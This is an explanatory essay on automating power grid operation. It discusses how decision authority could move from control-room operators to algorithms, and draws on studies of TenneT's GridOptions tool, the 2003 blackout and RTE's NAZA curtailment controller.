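# Handing Power Grid Control from Operators to Algorithms: What Must Be True First

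## How a power grid is operated and what is already automatic

A power grid carries electricity from power stations, wind and solar farms and batteries to the homes and businesses that use it. High-voltage transmission lines carry it over long distances, and lower-voltage distribution networks carry it the rest of the way. A system operator, such as RTE in France or TenneT in the Netherlands, runs one of these networks. The operators are the people on shift in its control room, who watch the grid day and night, decide what to change and give the instructions. A growing number of algorithms help them, and some already act on the grid without human approval. A handover is the transfer of authority over a stated set of decisions from operators to an algorithm. Whether a handover is sensible depends a good deal on who or what makes those decisions today.

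### What has to stay within limits

Generation has to match consumption from second to second, and frequency shows whether it does. The large generators on a grid turn in step, and frequency measures their shared speed. NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021), a training text from the body that oversees grid reliability in North America, compares frequency to the water level in a tank, which drops when customers draw more than the pumps supply. The normal value is 60 hertz (Hz) in North America and 50 Hz in Europe. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017), the EU law on running transmission grids, sets the standard range in continental Europe at only 0.05 Hz above or below normal.

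Voltage is the electrical pressure that pushes current, and unlike frequency it differs from place to place. The same law sets a range of 0.90 to 1.05 times the nominal value for the highest-voltage lines in continental Europe, or 360 to 420 kilovolts on a 400-kilovolt line. The Iberian blackout of April 2025 showed that too much voltage is as dangerous as too little.

Reactive power is the power that flows back and forth as alternating current builds up and collapses magnetic and electric fields in motors, transformers and lines many times a second. It does no useful work, but it uses up line capacity. A line rated at 1,000 megavolt-amperes is full when it carries 800 megawatts (MW) of useful power and 600 megavars of reactive power, because the two combine like the short sides of a right-angled triangle. Operators care about reactive power mainly because it affects voltage. Equipment that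 supplies it raises the local voltage, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage.

Line loading is the flow on a line as a share of what the line can carry. A 1,000 MW line carrying 560 MW is 56% loaded. Current heats the conductor and makes it sag towards the ground, but many lines can stand more than 100% loading for a short while. System operators in the EU must take these temporary overloads into account when they set limits.

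A line loaded to only 56% of its limit can still break the rule of N-1 security, which requires the grid to stay within limits after the loss of any single major component. Suppose two such lines, A and B, run side by side from a windy region to a city, each carrying 560 MW, and there is no other route. If lightning disconnects A, all 1,120 MW moves to B, whose loading jumps to 112%. The operators therefore need a remedial action even while both lines are working. This is a step that removes or prevents a violation of grid limits, such as switching a line or changing a generator's output. If no available remedial action would be enough, the European Commission's regulation classes the grid as being in the "alert state". Once a limit is broken, the grid is in the "emergency state".

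### Inside the control room

Measurements reach the control room through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), which collects readings from substations and power plants and carries commands back to them. According to NERC, most SCADA systems poll their data points in turn every two to six seconds, so the readings are taken at slightly different times. State estimation software combines them into one consistent picture of the grid. Contingency analysis then simulates the loss of each component on a list and checks for violations of operating limits. The European Commission requires this analysis to run at least every 15 minutes. For a list of 1,000 components, that means at least 96,000 simulations a day, too many to do by hand.

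The tools give operators much less help in deciding what to do next. According to *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020), a paper from RTE's research lab, operators search for remedial actions mostly by hand and from experience, then check the chosen one in a simulator. They work with forecasts in five-minute steps for the next few hours and with suggestions that planners prepared the day before.

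Operators also spend a lot of their time calling or messaging power plants, neighbouring system operators, distribution companies and the people coordinating work on site. Some of their instructions are remote commands to circuit breakers. Others go to a plant or a distribution company, which EU law obliges to carry them out.

All of this already depends on software. Under the same EU law, the grid is in the emergency state if the monitoring, switching or analysis tools are lost for more than 30 minutes, even if every line is within its limits.

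### Who or what decides, from milliseconds to days

When a fault occurs on a line, it must be isolated faster than a person can react, so the response is automatic. A protective relay detects the fault and signals a circuit breaker to open. According to IEEE's *Power Systems Protection*, this isolates the damaged section in as little as one to three cycles of the current, or 20 to 60 milliseconds at 50 Hz. An engineer chooses the relay's settings in advance.

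When a power station is suddenly lost, the grid responds within seconds. Frequency falls, the spinning mass of the remaining generators gives up some of its energy, and governors, which work like cruise control in a car, raise the generators' output. If frequency keeps falling, under-frequency relays cut off blocks of customers within seconds or fractions of a second, without an operator authorising it at the time. The EU's list of remedial actions also includes cutting off customers by hand, on a person's order. The harm to the customer is the same in both cases, but the time available to act is different.

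Governors stop the fall but do not bring frequency back to normal. Automatic generation control (AGC) does that. It is closed-loop control, meaning that an algorithm measures, decides and acts repeatedly without waiting for a person. Every few seconds it computes how far its area is out of balance. In an example from NERC, an area has agreed to buy 300 MW from its neighbours but is importing 310 MW, so it is 10 MW short. Frequency is slightly high, at 60.01 Hz, which on its own would require the area to generate 5 MW less. Overall, the area should therefore generate 5 MW more. AGC software does this calculation and signals the generators. Operators monitor the result and make further adjustments.

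Legal requirements for automation vary by place. The European Commission requires transmission system operators to run automatic frequency restoration "in a closed-loop manner", alongside a manual process that works through instructions. But the rules as written in 2017 let the system operators of Great Britain and Ireland ask their regulators for permission not to run the automatic process, if a cost-benefit analysis supported this.

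Over minutes, the main task is dispatch, which means choosing which plants and batteries run and at what output. Great Britain's system operator, National Grid ESO, launched a tool for this in December 2023. Operators choose from a pre-selected, optimised list of units and can send hundreds of instructions with a single button (National Grid ESO, 2023). The trade magazine Utility Week reported that they can also remove units and rerun the optimiser, and that the tool at first covered only batteries and small generating units. National Grid ESO, since renamed NESO, now says that operators can dispatch many units of all types at once from a list in price order.

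Operators manage congestion and planned outages over hours and days. Congestion arises when the power people want to move exceeds what the lines can securely carry. Switching a line is quick, but starting a power station can take hours, so some remedies have to begin long before the overload. Planners also have to agree with neighbouring system operators when a line can come out of service for repair. People make most of these decisions, guided by simulations, but the division of work is shifting. Modo Energy's *NESO Roadmap 2026* reported that NESO planned, from April 2026, to have operators set the limit on a congested part of the grid while an optimiser weighs prices and technical constraints within that limit.

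So "automating the grid" means moving an existing boundary between what operators do and what automatic systems do. Marot, Kelly and colleagues (2022), in *Perspectives on Future Power System Control Centers for Energy Transition*, recall that operators once manually dispatched generation, forecast demand and reconnected every line after a fault. AGC and market systems now do much of the dispatch, software does the forecasting, and automatic reclosing handles many of the reconnections. Operators still do planned switching, study the grid before outages and step in when something fails and does not reclose. They are also the fallback, meaning that they take over when an algorithm stops. If AGC fails, for example, they dispatch generation manually.

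This history may support the next handover less than it seems to. AGC controls one number, with a known target and feedback within seconds. Congestion can't be reduced to a single number, and 20 switches that can each be open or closed give over a million combinations. The algorithms differ too. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, contrasts older automation, whose fixed rules give predictable output, with AI systems, whose output is probabilistic and depends on context. In the 2020 paper, the RTE team went further and argued that a fully autonomous grid falls short because only people could reasonably provide the coordination, accountability and explanations it needs. AI has become far more capable since then, which weakens the point about explanations more than the point about accountability, because accountability concerns who answers for a decision.

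### One congestion problem in four modes

An operator and an algorithm can share control of a grid in several ways. The example of lines A and B, which uses invented figures, shows how these differ.

At 14:00 the forecast shows that by 14:30 each line will carry 560 MW, so losing one would put the other at 112%. An algorithm finds two remedies. The first is to switch equipment at a substation to open a third route, which would leave B at 97% if A failed. This costs nothing in fuel, but breakers can fail, and EU rules require system operators to consider that risk. The second is to cut wind output by 130 MW and raise output at a gas plant near the city by the same amount, which would leave B at 99% if A failed. This would cost £20,800, based on a net cost of £80 per megawatt-hour for two hours.

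In **advice mode**, the algorithm proposes remedies, and the operator decides what to do and does it. The operator sees both remedies, tests the switching in the simulator, phones the neighbouring control room whose area the third route crosses, and sends the breaker commands. In this example, the process takes eight minutes. An algorithm that can only inform or recommend is a decision-support tool.

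In **approval mode**, the algorithm prepares the switching sequence but carries it out only if the operator accepts. This might take two minutes, most of it spent checking. If the operator is busy and doesn't respond, the sequence doesn't run and B stays exposed.

In **supervised automatic mode**, the algorithm acts by itself while an operator watches and can stop it. For example, if the algorithm is due to switch at 14:05 and the operator turns away to answer the phone at 14:04, the switching still goes ahead.

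In **unattended automatic mode**, the algorithm acts by itself and nobody is assigned to watch each action. The operator may notice a changed line on the diagram or read about it in the log. People control the algorithm through rules they set beforehand, for example that it may use a particular switch but may never cut more than 50 MW of wind.

The time saved matters most when several problems occur at once. Suppose a storm creates three such problems and the lines can withstand the overload for 20 minutes. One operator would need 24 minutes in advice mode, which is too long, but only six in approval mode.

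The largest change is from approval mode to supervised automatic mode, because an operator's silence blocks an action in the first and lets it proceed in the second. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, also treat this distinction as the crucial one for critical infrastructure. They use "human-in-the-loop" when a person must approve an action and "human-on-the-loop" when a person may override it. They would keep approval for restoring service and reconfiguring a network, and allow full automation for millisecond balancing. They base their reasoning on published research and standards, without operating data. They also describe a "human-in-command" arrangement, in which people set the goals, limits and thresholds for escalation. On a grid, this is better seen as a layer above all four modes, since somebody sets limits in every one.

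A mode can involve less human judgment than its name suggests. British bulk dispatch is approval mode, because no instructions go out until an operator presses the button. But an operator who spends one minute checking a batch of 200 instructions has only 0.3 seconds for each, so they may notice that the total looks odd but can't judge any single instruction.

### Dividing a decision into parts

The modes describe who makes the final decision but little of the work that comes before it, much of which is already automatic even where operators decide everything. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), the usual framework for describing this, divides a task into gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting, each of which can have its own level of automation. For deciding, the paper's scale runs from 1, where the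 computer offers no help, to 10, where it decides everything and ignores the person. Approval mode corresponds to level 5. At level 6, the computer acts unless the person vetoes the action within a set time.

Applied to the tasks above, the division looks like this:

| Task | Gathering | Analysing | Deciding | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing a fault | Relay | Relay | Relay, with settings from an engineer | Circuit breaker |
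| Restoring frequency | SCADA | AGC | AGC | Generators, on AGC's signal |
| Bulk dispatch in Great Britain | Dispatch platform | Optimiser | Operator accepts, or removes units and re-runs | Dispatch platform |
| Relieving congestion by switching | SCADA | Contingency analysis, then the operator's own simulations | Operator | Operator, by remote command |

The columns differ for practical reasons. A wrong reading does no harm until somebody acts on it, and other measurements will often reveal the error first. A simulation can be rerun without affecting the grid. Sending a breaker command is mechanically simple once someone has chosen the right breaker. Deciding is harder to automate because it may depend on things that sensors don't measure, such as a repair crew running late or a promise to a neighbouring system operator. It is also the step that somebody has to answer for afterwards.

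The paper that proposed the types-and-levels model of automation warned that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. An operator who used to search for remedies and now approves them has a different job, with different ways of going wrong. Some researchers doubt that this kind of model can predict how that job will turn out. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to another critic, agreed that models of types and levels may not describe how operators of complex systems behave. Shneiderman (2020) objects to any single scale on which more automation has to mean less human control, and argues that designers should aim for a high degree of both. AGC fits that description fairly well, because it runs continuously while people set its targets, monitor its error and can take over the dispatch.

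The table is best read as a record of who does what. It does not show that a system operator with excellent software in the first two columns is any closer to changing the third.

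## Whether shared decision tools prepare the way for automation

Some system operators are giving their control rooms much better tools for analysing and relieving congestion, and some designers of this software see it as a first step towards automation. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, Koster's 2025 Delft University of Technology thesis on TenneT's control rooms, cites guidance from the EU's aviation safety agency in which AI moves from giving advice to sharing decisions and then to advanced automation. Koster adds that skipping a level isn't feasible. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, by Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, applies the same idea to GridOptions, a tool that helps TenneT's operators relieve congestion. They argue that the tool must prove reliable, robust and explainable enough as an adviser before anyone explores a more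 advanced role for it.

The claim that shared decision tools prepare the way for automation has a modest version and a strong one. The modest version is that using these tools produces things a later handover will need, such as reliable data and written rules. The strong version is that an algorithm's good performance in advice mode justifies giving it some authority to act.

The evidence supports the modest version fairly well. It supports the strong version much less, because advice mode tests the algorithm and the operator together. Suppose an algorithm proposes 100 plans, ten of them unsafe, and the operator rejects nine of those ten and accepts the rest. One of the 91 plans that reach the grid is unsafe, a failure rate of about 1%. If the algorithm then acts alone on the same problems, all ten unsafe plans reach the grid, and the failure rate is 10%.

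Not every handover needs a stage in which the algorithm only advises the operator. A protective relay, for example, has to act within milliseconds, too fast for an operator to follow its advice.

### What operators ask each other by telephone

An algorithm that takes over a decision also takes over the sense-making behind it, which means working out what is happening, why, and what may follow. In a control room, several people usually do this together, much of it by telephone.

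On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut off power to around 50 million people in the United States and Canada. A failure of the alarm software at FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio, contributed to it. The software stopped working early that afternoon and gave no sign that it had. The joint US-Canadian investigation found that the operators didn't know this for more than an hour. They had no alarms to alert them to trouble on their grid, and some of the clues they did get came from phone calls.

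*A Sensemaking Perspective on Situation Awareness in Power Grid Operations*, a paper from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the US, proposes that people investigating operators' errors ask why what the operators saw made sense to them at the time. At FirstEnergy, the lack of new alarms made sense to the operators because it normally means the grid has no new faults. An algorithm that got its information from the same alarm software would have had the same reason to do nothing.

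The laboratory also studied what operators said to one another that day. In *Human Factors for Situation Assessment in Power Grid Operations*, Guttromson, Greitzer and colleagues (2007) went through 619 pages of telephone transcripts, with more than 400 speakers at over 50 organisations. They chose nine conversations of common types for close analysis. Nearly a third of the exchanges they observed were greetings or attempts to find the right person. Many others concerned the physical state of the grid, such as whether a line was out or how heavily it was loaded. The caller could usually have found these facts on a display or in another data source.

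Interviews with eight experts on the blackout helped to explain the calls. Operators phoned to check their information because people and machines make mistakes, some readings are estimates rather than measurements, and a neighbour's software may have fuller or newer data. They also phoned to learn things that no sensor records, such as which actions a neighbour had started, which it was considering and how long they would take. Guttromson and colleagues concluded that operators would still have reason to phone each other even if every control room had complete data on every area.

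Nine conversations from one exceptional day can't show how often each kind of call occurs, and the study is nearly twenty years old. But Koster saw similar behaviour while observing eight TenneT operators over two half-shifts. Operators formed a theory about the grid and then looked for evidence in several systems. For example, they checked electricity prices to judge whether power producers would cut output without being asked. In one case, the forecast had missed congestion. The senior operator isolated part of the grid as a quick fix, which temporarily raised the risk, and then compared forecasts with live readings by hand to find the cause. The forecasts ran only every one to three hours and came without explanations.

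A phone call can therefore check a reading against another source and reveal what somebody intends to do. The example of lines A and B shows why an algorithm needs information about intentions. At 14:05 the algorithm opens the third route, through the neighbouring area, so that B would be at 97% instead of 112% if A failed. But the neighbouring control room has promised a repair crew that a line on that route will be out of service from 14:20. At 14:05 every reading still shows the line in service. At 14:20 the third route closes, and losing A would again put B at 112%.

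An operator would have learned of the plan from a phone call. An algorithm can take account of it only if somebody enters it in a shared schedule, keeps the entry up to date and connects the algorithm to that schedule. Better measurement of the grid doesn't help, because measurements don't show what someone has promised to do.

### How GridOptions works, step by step

GridOptions addresses the narrower task of finding useful ways to switch equipment inside substations. A substation often has two busbars, the heavy conductors to which its lines connect, joined by a switch called a coupler. Operators can change the paths available to the current by opening the coupler and moving some lines from one busbar to the other.

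Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, in *GridOptions Tool*, describe the first version. It covers nine substations on the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid, in an area where many solar parks want to connect, and it plans one day ahead:

1. The tool loads a model of the grid and the forecast of generation and consumption for each time step of the next day.
2. It calculates the load on every line for every permitted arrangement of the substations, both with all equipment working and after each single loss. To save time, it uses a simplified calculation that ignores reactive power and differences in voltage. It leaves out arrangements with more than three open couplers and those in which one failure would cut off part of the grid.
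3. It keeps the arrangements that stay within limits for the longest, and makes sure that every time step has several to choose from.
4. It combines them into strategies. A strategy is a schedule that gives the arrangement for each time step of the day. The tool looks for the schedules with the lowest total cost, where "cost" combines line loading, the number of open couplers and the amount of switching. It repeats the search with many different weights for these factors.
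5. It groups similar strategies and keeps the best few from each group, which leaves 20 to 30.
6. It checks these again with a full calculation, in the simulator that TenneT already uses for its daily work.
7. It shows the results in a table, with warnings in yellow and red. The operator compares strategies, looks at individual lines and switches, and chooses one.

The weights in step 4 reflect a judgment about risk. In a simplified example with invented figures, one strategy makes no changes at the substations all day, and the highest line loading is 99%. Another switches twice and keeps the highest loading to 85%. Suppose each percentage point above 80 adds one point to a strategy's score, each switching adds five, and the lower score is better. The scores are then 19 and 15, which favors switching. If each switching adds ten points instead, the scores are 19 and 25, which favors leaving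 the grid alone. GridOptions can show operators both strategies and let them decide whether lower loading or less switching matters more that day. If an algorithm acted by itself, somebody would have to set the weights beforehand.

TenneT simplified the tool when it first put it into service. The full search took too long, and operators would have struggled with unfamiliar strategies every day, because they need to understand a strategy thoroughly before they apply it. The tool offered a fixed shortlist of strategies and ran only steps 6 and 7 each day. The developers ran the search separately on historical days, with the idea of updating the list perhaps once a month after going through new strategies with the operators.

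Viebahn and colleagues report that fairly simple strategies can often cut the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20%, though they leave the detailed analysis to a later article. The shortlist was a sensible way to introduce the tool, but because people had already looked through the options, early experience in the control room gives little evidence of how the full search would perform there.

### What the 2025 user study measured

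In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool for Power Grid Congestion*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) tested GridOptions with all eight senior operators who use it. The researchers noted who needed help as each operator worked through 11 small tasks in the control room. The operators also answered a questionnaire about AI tools. Three of them had a second session, in which they used the tool freely and rated it. The researchers picked two of the three for their excellent results in the first session, so that unfamiliarity with the tool wouldn't distort the ratings, while the third had done less well.

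| Measure (0 to 100) | Average score | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 90 | 8 |
| Trust | 69.2 | 8 |
| Usability | 91.7 | 3 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 0 | 3 |

Four operators completed every task without help, and nobody failed a task. The score of 90 therefore means that senior operators can navigate the software. It doesn't measure whether they choose better remedies with it or whether the grid is safer. The workload score comes from three people doing a few tasks, and Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that it might differ in a busier or more stressful situation.

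The trust score reflects operators who had little familiarity with AI tools, were neutral about relying on them and were positive about their potential. The researchers measured trust only once, so they call it an open question whether using GridOptions raised it. If advice mode is supposed partly to build familiarity, a system operator would want to measure trust at the start and again after a year.

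The test's biggest gap as evidence for a handover is that the tool never gave poor advice, so an operator who accepted every plan would score the same as one who judged each plan carefully. Adding one bad plan per operator wouldn't be enough to show that operators reliably catch bad plans. If they missed 30% of them, eight trials would still show no misses about one time in 17.

In the recordings, operators sometimes skipped the final step, reviewing the exact switching actions, because they already knew them. That is reasonable with familiar strategies, but if the tool later proposed new ones, the same habit would remove a check, and a log of accepted plans wouldn't show that the step had been skipped.

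### Getting operators' knowledge into the software

GridOptions passes information in only one direction. An operator who knows that a repair crew is running late can reject a strategy, but can't give the tool the reason or ask for a strategy that avoids the problem.

Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, followed up the user study with a design for two-way work. It sets out a different pattern for each amount of time available:

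- **In real time**, after an unexpected outage, the operator limits the search to one region and to less than five minutes, then picks a single plan from the results.
- **Later the same day**, the operator fixes the arrangement of one substation that looks promising and asks the AI to optimise a second one around it. Repeating this builds a set of plans to use in stages as the forecast becomes clearer.
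- **A day ahead**, when weather forecasts disagree, the operator asks for strategies under two forecasts and has the AI test each strategy against the other forecast.

The researchers developed these patterns from two sessions in TenneT's control room and drew up a prototype of the screens. They did not test whether operators make better or faster decisions this way.

The design could help a later handover, because each restriction an operator enters records part of their reasoning in a form a computer can store. But it also gives operators more to do in each decision, which is the opposite of unattended automatic mode. The same-day pattern does transfer one small task to the software, which is monitoring the plan. After adopting a plan, the operator sets the system to repeat the study as forecasts change and to raise an alert if the plan stops working, though people still do the switching.

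Researchers can also capture operators' reasoning by asking for it. In *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026) showed experts at European system operators plans for switching a grid's topology, or pattern of connections, and asked "would you switch this topology, and if not why?" They turned the answers into constraints for optimisation software. These include relieving overloads without creating new ones, keeping voltages within safe limits, using few switching actions and coordinating with neighbouring grids.

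Some objections can be written as rules. If operators reject a plan because it needs a switch that has no remote control, the software can exclude that switch. TenneT's developers list this change for a future version of GridOptions. Coordination with neighbours is much harder to write as a rule. A rule can require the neighbour's agreement, but somebody still has to obtain it, as the operators in 2003 did by phone. The method also finds only the objections that operators raise to the sample plans, so they may object to an unusual flaw in a later plan for a reason that isn't on the list.

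A newer tool has a very powerful search but still leaves much of the assessment to people. *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut, 2026) describes software that planners at two European system operators are evaluating. On one grid, it tried 768,064 arrangements in three minutes, and the best cut the total overload from 1,269 to 160 MW. On the other grid, only 16.9% of the candidates from the fast search passed the full check that followed. Even the full check doesn't cover short circuits or dynamic stability, which is the grid's ability to settle after a disturbance, so the developers rely on people to study these. The results for each grid come from a single moment on a historical day, and the developers warn that other moments give very different results.

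The final choice also stays with people. On the second grid, the plan with the least overload left 905 MW of it, split two substations and disconnected two lines. Another plan left 918 MW and needed no splits. Westerbeck and colleagues expect operators to prefer the simpler plan, because the 13 MW difference barely exceeds a typical forecast error and each extra switching action adds risk. A rule could capture that preference, but it would be harder to write one for the first grid, where only combinations of actions helped. If a breaker failed halfway through such a sequence, the grid could end up worse than before.

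### What carries over to a handover

The most certain benefit of using an advisory tool first is cleaner data. Any algorithm needs a correct model of the grid, and daily use of the tool exposes errors while an operator is still reviewing the results. Preparing the data takes considerable work. In the trial on two European grids, importing it took seven of the 15 minutes available, largely because the software had to assemble the grid model from more than 50 files. The benefit is only partial if the tool works a day ahead and the later algorithm acts in real time, because live measurements have faults that day-ahead forecasts won't reveal.

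Written constraints carry over as well, and they are useful even if the handover never happens, because new operators can learn from them.

A log of switching actions alone is a poor basis for comparing an algorithm with human operators. *Integrated Topology and Redispatch Optimization of Real-World Power Transmission Systems using Branch-and-Benders-Cut* (2026) reports a trial with German system operators on 1,704 hourly cases from 71 historical days. The researchers couldn't fairly compare their algorithm's choices with what the operators had done, because the operators may have had better forecasts by the time they acted and the model left out some of the constraints on their work. To make such a comparison later, a system operator needs to store the forecast its operators saw, the options they had and their reasons for refusing any of them. It has to start early, because nobody can reliably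 reconstruct those reasons years afterwards.

Familiarity is also useful because operators learn where the algorithm tends to be weak. But in advice mode they practise comparing plans before anything happens. In supervised automatic mode they would have to notice a bad action in progress and stop it, which is a different skill.

Other requirements of a handover don't build up in advice mode, however long it lasts, including evidence of how the algorithm behaves when nobody checks it. Each action changes the grid the algorithm must manage next. In advice mode, the operator corrects poor plans, so the algorithm rarely has to deal with the results of its own mistakes. Acting alone, it might make a poor choice at 14:00 and face an unfamiliar grid at 14:15.

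Daily use also provides little evidence about rare events. If a dangerous combination of faults and weather occurs on average once in ten years, a year of use has only about a one in ten chance of including it, so proof before deployment has to come from another source.

An algorithm doesn't gain legal authority by giving good advice. Power stations must follow a system operator's instructions because the law requires them to. Even after ten years of excellent advice, an algorithm has no more right to issue those instructions than it had on its first day, unless someone authorized to grant that right has done so.

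### Where the path should lead

The framework by Leyli-abadi and colleagues comes from AI4REALNET, an EU-funded research project on AI in power grids, railways and air traffic control. It describes three ways of dividing work between the operator and the AI. In the first, the AI assists while the operator keeps full control, which corresponds to advice mode. In the second, both observe, decide and act, and keep each other informed. In the third, the AI carries out simple functions by itself while the operator directs and combines them, which is close to supervised automatic mode. GridOptions offers only the first, and researchers disagree about whether it should be a step toward automation.

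The argument for starting with assistance and moving to autonomy later is that mistakes do less harm in advice mode. A bad plan there wastes a few minutes of an operator's time, whereas the same plan in automatic mode can overload a line. It makes sense to find faulty data and missing rules while operators still review the plans. The technical step from adviser to controller may also be small. LF Energy's *AINETUS*, an early-stage open-source project that grew out of AI4REALNET, includes agents that learn by trial and error in a simulated grid, where they act without approval. They become advisers, the role LF Energy intends for them, only through the surrounding software and the control room's rules.

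The weakness of this position is that its supporters haven't said when a tool should move beyond giving advice. Leyli-abadi and colleagues ask for "sufficiently demonstrated" reliability but give no figure, test or period. They note that GridOptions still lacks measures of its uncertainty, robustness and reliability. Without a threshold, a tool could stay advisory indefinitely, or gain authority simply because people are used to it.

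Others see joint work as the goal in itself. In *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025) argue that people and AI have complementary strengths and should keep learning from each other. This is persuasive for power grids, because software can try hundreds of thousands of arrangements in minutes, while the operator knows what operators in the neighbouring control room have promised. Operators who work on these problems every day also keep the skills they'll need if the algorithm stops working.

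However, joint work takes time. Mussi and colleagues use a "last time to decide", which is the deadline minus the time an action needs to take effect. If a line will overload at 14:30 and a gas plant needs 20 minutes to raise its output, the last time to decide is 14:10. A problem that appears at 13:40 leaves half an hour for discussion, but one that appears at 14:09 leaves only a minute, enough for the operator to do little more than accept or reject the suggestion on the screen. Real examples of people and AI learning from each other in this way are also still limited.

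In their 2020 paper, Marot and colleagues proposed an assistant to make operators more efficient while their skills continue to grow, not to move the grid toward autonomy. They contrasted this purpose with a scale for automatic trains that runs from manual driving to unattended operation. They accepted that automation might eventually take over some tasks, but argued that operators should remain responsible for the grid. They also warned that persuasive recommendations could erode the expertise that operators need when a system fails.

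Accountability remains their strongest argument, because someone has to answer for a blackout however capable AI becomes. Their argument that AI is good at fast pattern recognition but lacks slow, deliberate reasoning is outdated, because AI can now reason this way.

Accountability requires that someone be responsible, but not that an operator on shift approve each action. The engineer who sets a protective relay already answers for what it does, without being there when it trips a line. Requiring the responsible person to be an operator on shift would take a further reason, such as that only someone in the control room is likely to know about promises and late repair crews.

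Shneiderman argues that designers should aim for both high automation and high human control. If he is right, much of this dispute is about the wrong question. GridOptions is a good example. It automates nearly all of the search, which gives operators more control because they can choose among checked strategies they would never have had time to find. An algorithm that acts by itself can also leave people in control, as AGC does by working to targets they set.

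But setting an algorithm's targets and limits is different from controlling a particular action. In the example of the neighbour's repair crew, the operator could have set every limit correctly and the algorithm would still have opened a route that was about to close. How much control the operator had would then depend on how soon they noticed and whether line A stayed in service until they did.

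## What grid automation already in service shows

Automation already in service can show how an algorithm behaves when nobody checks its actions, which advice mode can't. In France, automatic controllers cut the output of wind and solar farms without an operator's approval. On many distribution grids, switches reroute power around a fault within about a minute. Other schemes disconnect a power station almost as soon as a line fails. People accept each for particular reasons, and each has its own ways of failing.

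### NAZA and the grid it works on

RTE's NAZA (New Zonal Adaptive Automaton) exists because RTE stopped building enough lines to carry every peak of wind and solar output. According to its network plan (RTE, 2025), RTE now builds less, or builds later, and temporarily cuts the output of some farms when the grid would otherwise overload. Producers receive compensation for this curtailment.

The policy made room for 18 gigawatts of extra capacity between 2021 and 2024 and avoided about €1.8 billion of investment, according to *Développement d’un réseau électrique intelligent* (2025), a report by France's energy regulator, CRE. Curtailment cost about €15 million a year. Forty years at that rate would cost only €600 million, although curtailment is rising.

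But the policy also creates a new job. Somebody or something has to cut the right farms by the right amount, often in several rural areas on the same windy afternoon. Parisot (2025), in *New Zonal Adaptive Automaton (NAZA)*, shows how RTE divides the work into three layers:

- **Days to minutes ahead**, tools in the control centre use forecasts and a view of the whole grid to take preventive action and to send each NAZA its set-points, the target values it should follow.
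- **Within seconds**, each NAZA corrects overloads in an area of about ten substations on the 63 and 90 kilovolt grid. This is closed-loop control.
- **Within milliseconds**, protection in the substations acts as a last resort to keep equipment and people safe.

### How the controller works out what to cut

NAZA uses model predictive control. The controller predicts what will happen over the next minute or so, calculates the best series of actions, carries out only the first, then measures the grid and starts again. *Zonal congestion management mixing large battery storage systems and generation curtailment* (Straub, Olaru and colleagues, 2018) sets out a complete design of this kind. Three of the four researchers worked at RTE. They tested the design in simulation, and the controllers now in service may differ in detail.

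The controller repeats its three-part calculation every two seconds, too often for an operator to approve each result.

**Predicted flows.** The flow on line *l* at the next step is the present flow minus the effect of the controller's own orders:

F(l, t+1) = F(l, t) − Σ a(l, n) × [c(n, t−22) + b(n, t)]

Here *c* is the extra curtailment ordered at place *n*, and *b* is the extra battery charging there. The number *a*(*l*, *n*) is the share of each megawatt at *n* that flows along line *l*. If *a* is 0.36, cutting 10 MW at *n* takes 3.6 MW off the line. A battery responds in about a second, but a wind or solar farm takes about 45 seconds, so the curtailment affecting the flow now is what the controller ordered 22 steps ago.

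**Limits.** Each flow must stay within the line's limit L:

|F(l, t)| ≤ L(l, t) + s(l, t), where s is zero or more

In normal conditions, L is the limit set by the line's temperature, minus a small margin. After a fault, the limit starts higher and comes down in stages, because a line can exceed its normal limit for a short time, for example by 15 MW for one minute. The term s is any overload the controller can't prevent. Without it, the calculation would have no solution in the worst situations, and the controller would have nothing to send. The calculation also includes limits on how much each farm can cut and how much energy the battery can hold.

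**Cost.** Among all the series of actions that meet the limits, the controller looks for the one with the lowest total of

p × C² + q × (E − E\*)² + r × c² + v × b² + s²

added up over all the steps, places and lines. C is the amount of curtailment in force, E is the energy in the battery and E\* is the level somebody wants it to have. The weights p, q, r and v make curtailment more expensive than using the battery. In this design, instructions from the layer above can enter as target values such as E\*.

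The simulations used an area of central France with 22 lines, 11 places where the controller could curtail output and one 30 MW battery, at Massiac. In one test, a fault pushed the flow from Massiac to Brioude up to 88 MW, above the line's limit. Each megawatt of battery charging lowered that flow by 0.36 MW, so charging at full power lowered it by 10.8 MW. This wasn't enough, so the controller also cut generation at Massiac, where each megawatt cut had the most effect.

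In another test, the line from Massiac to Peyrusse was also overloaded. For that line and Massiac, a is −0.27, so charging the battery makes the overload worse. The controller reduced the charging to 23 MW and cut generation at Allan, which relieves both lines. A 20 MW cut there would reduce the flow to Brioude by 14.3 MW and the flow to Peyrusse by 3.4 MW. An operator could work this out for two lines in a few minutes, but the need to do it for 22 lines within a minute, while the wind changes, is a good reason to use an algorithm.

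### Where this kind of controller is weak

The controller in these simulations doesn't forecast wind, sunshine or demand. It assumes that only its own orders will change the power flows over the next minute or so. When Straub and colleagues made generation and demand vary, some curtailment took effect after conditions had changed and was too small. The battery made up the difference. An area without a battery would need a larger safety margin and would therefore cut more generation than necessary.

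Wrong values of a(l, n) are a more serious problem. The values depend on which lines and switches are in service, including some outside the controller's area. If somebody changes the grid's topology and the controller still uses the old values, its predictions will be wrong. Often this does little harm. If the true value is 0.20 and the controller uses 0.36, charging the battery by 30 MW reduces the line's flow by 6 MW instead of the predicted 10.8 MW. The next measurement shows that the line is still overloaded, and the controller orders more charging.

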